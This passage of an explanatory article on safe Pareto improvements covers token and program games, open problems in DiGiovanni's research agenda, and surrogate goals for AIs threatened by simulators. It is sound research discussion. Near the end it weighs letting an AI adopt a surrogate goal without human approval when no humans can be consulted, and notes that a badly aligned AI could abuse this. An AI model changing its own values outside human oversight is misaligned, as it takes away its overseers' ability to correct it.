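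To find out how often such agreements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine moves per player. Basic token games offered a safe improvement in 9.0% of them, token games with money-burning in 10.6%, and token games with payments in 46.3%. In 71% of the cases where payments offered an improvement, only one player could gain, so both could gain in only about 13% of all the games. In roughly 8% of all the games, both could gain but preferred different improvements, so they could fight over which one to adopt. Real conflicts don't have random payoffs, so the percentages are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often any of them would help.

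### Whether each side would agree

Even if a change would benefit everyone, a player may reject it for fear of looking weak. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies this problem for players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code.

In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their employers. The first employer values slot one at 3 and slot two at 1, and the second values them the other way round. Both value slot three at 1 and no meeting at 0. If each assistant insists on its employer's favourite slot, there is no meeting. An assistant running a "renegotiation program" still demands its employer's favourite, but if the demands clash and the other assistant's program has a matching clause, both accept slot three.

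Adding the clause seems to carry no risk, because it changes nothing unless the other program has a matching clause, in which case both employers do better. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players will always be willing to renegotiate if they are certain that nobody will treat them worse for it and if they choose to renegotiate whenever it makes no difference to their expected payoff. The proof also assumes that the programs can read each other perfectly and that the players submit them independently.

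Players may still disagree about which fallback to use. Call an outcome efficient if neither player could gain without the other losing. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, both players will accept a fallback that gives each at least their own lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In Chicken, that payoff is 1, which is what a driver gets by swerving when the other doesn't.

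If drivers count on a fallback worth 1 replacing a crash worth −9, they can end up worse off, even though the fallback is much better than a crash worth −2. The fallback makes reckless demands safer. Daring then gets a driver 1 against someone who dares, the same as swerving, and 5 against someone who swerves, compared with 3 for swerving. Both drivers might as well dare every time, in which case each gets 1, less than the 2.67 they could expect from the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token game avoids this by keeping the incentives the same.

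DiGiovanni's research agenda treats this as an open problem. An agent's partners will want some assurance that it isn't demanding more because it has a fallback, and DiGiovanni describes two possible standards. Under "participation independence", the agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the arrangement. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not join. An agent that demands 60% either way, but would have demanded only 50% had it known the other side would not join, meets the first standard and fails the second. The reckless drivers could also meet the first and fail the second. Nobody has established which standard partners would insist on.

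The Center on Long-Term Risk published the agenda in April 2026, after a workshop at which outside researchers stressed the need to clarify the basic concepts, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026). Several other questions remain:

- The published results assume that players commit independently. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument survives when one side can commit first and influence the other, but DiGiovanni says it needs a more careful check.
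- Agents may punish anyone who uses these arrangements if they judge opponents by crude signs, such as whether they renegotiate at all. One of the algorithms in the program-games paper also needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.
- Players must be able to verify what an opponent *would* have done in other circumstances, and it isn't clear whether any version of the idea can do without this. Visibly giving an AI a surrogate goal and then letting it handle all the bargaining might be enough.
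- Nobody knows how an AI's views on decision theory would affect its willingness to take part. DiGiovanni hopes to hand this question to future AI research assistants.

### A stand-in for punishing copies

Simulators who threatened to punish copies of a rogue AI could waste computing time instead, which would be harmless and the closest equivalent to burning money. If torturing a copy would take a year on a certain computer, the simulators could have that computer do a year of useless arithmetic, provided the AI had arranged to treat the two as equally bad.

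An AI and its simulators could settle on this with little communication. The real AI can't send a message to the other future, but simulators who reproduce the AI also reproduce any surrogate goal it adopts. They can then find that goal in the copy's code. Baumann expected faithful simulations to solve the credibility problem in much the same way. The promise could also state in advance that the simulators will target whatever surrogate a copy has chosen, and the real AI could read this along with the rest of the promise.

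If the simulators haven't made a promise that the AI can read, it has to guess whether they will look for a surrogate goal and respect it. Baumann suggests that agents who can't communicate may need a Schelling point, an option each chooses because it stands out and they expect the others to choose it too. He was thinking of several potential victims trying to pick the same surrogate. Simulators don't need to guess which surrogate the AI picked, but the AI still has to expect them to look for it and respect it. A capable AI might reason that simulators who care only about results lose nothing by threatening the surrogate goal instead, though nobody has shown that this reasoning would be enough.

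The greater difficulty is that the AI can't inspect the simulators to learn how reluctant they would be to punish a copy. Decent people would be reluctant to torture one mostly for moral reasons, which don't apply to running useless arithmetic. Survivors who would have been ashamed to carry out the original threat could easily carry out the new one. Humans might welcome this, since it would make their threat more believable without requiring cruelty. But an AI that expects its simulators to be decent would do better to keep its original goals and rely on their reluctance.

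Simulators who want revenge want the copy to suffer, so a painless substitute is no use to them. Surrogate goals would work best with a threatener that is sure to carry out its threat but doesn't care what form the punishment takes. A machine following irrevocable instructions might fit this description if its instructions allowed for a substitute.

The substitute also has to be harmless to the copy itself. A sentient AI that came to dread useless arithmetic as much as torture might suffer while the computer performed it. DiGiovanni points out that an agent doesn't have to change its preferences, only how readily it concedes to each threat. Three-step scaffolding works this way, because the model that makes the decision never acquires a dislike of burning money. An AI that might be sentient should therefore change how it responds to threats without changing what it dreads. Neither method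 would protect conscious bystanders in the simulation.

Other safe Pareto improvements are harder to apply. In a token game, both sides have to reveal their moves and then act on the result, and in a program game, each has to read the other's code. The real AI can't play either game with simulators it never meets. DiGiovanni also describes AIs that would honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, but they would have to share a world where they can divide the spoils.

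Surrogate goals look more promising as protection for humans. The simulated AI that threatened its human simulators with torture wanted only paperclips. If an AI bargained for those people and treated wasted computing time as seriously as torture, the paperclip AI could threaten to waste computing time instead and have the same chance of getting what it wanted.

DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, and worries that developers could rule them out by accident. A prudent-seeming rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans, and expects it to add very little risk. But the AI would have to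 decide for itself whether a new goal was a surrogate and whether humans were out of reach, and a badly aligned AI could abuse both judgements.
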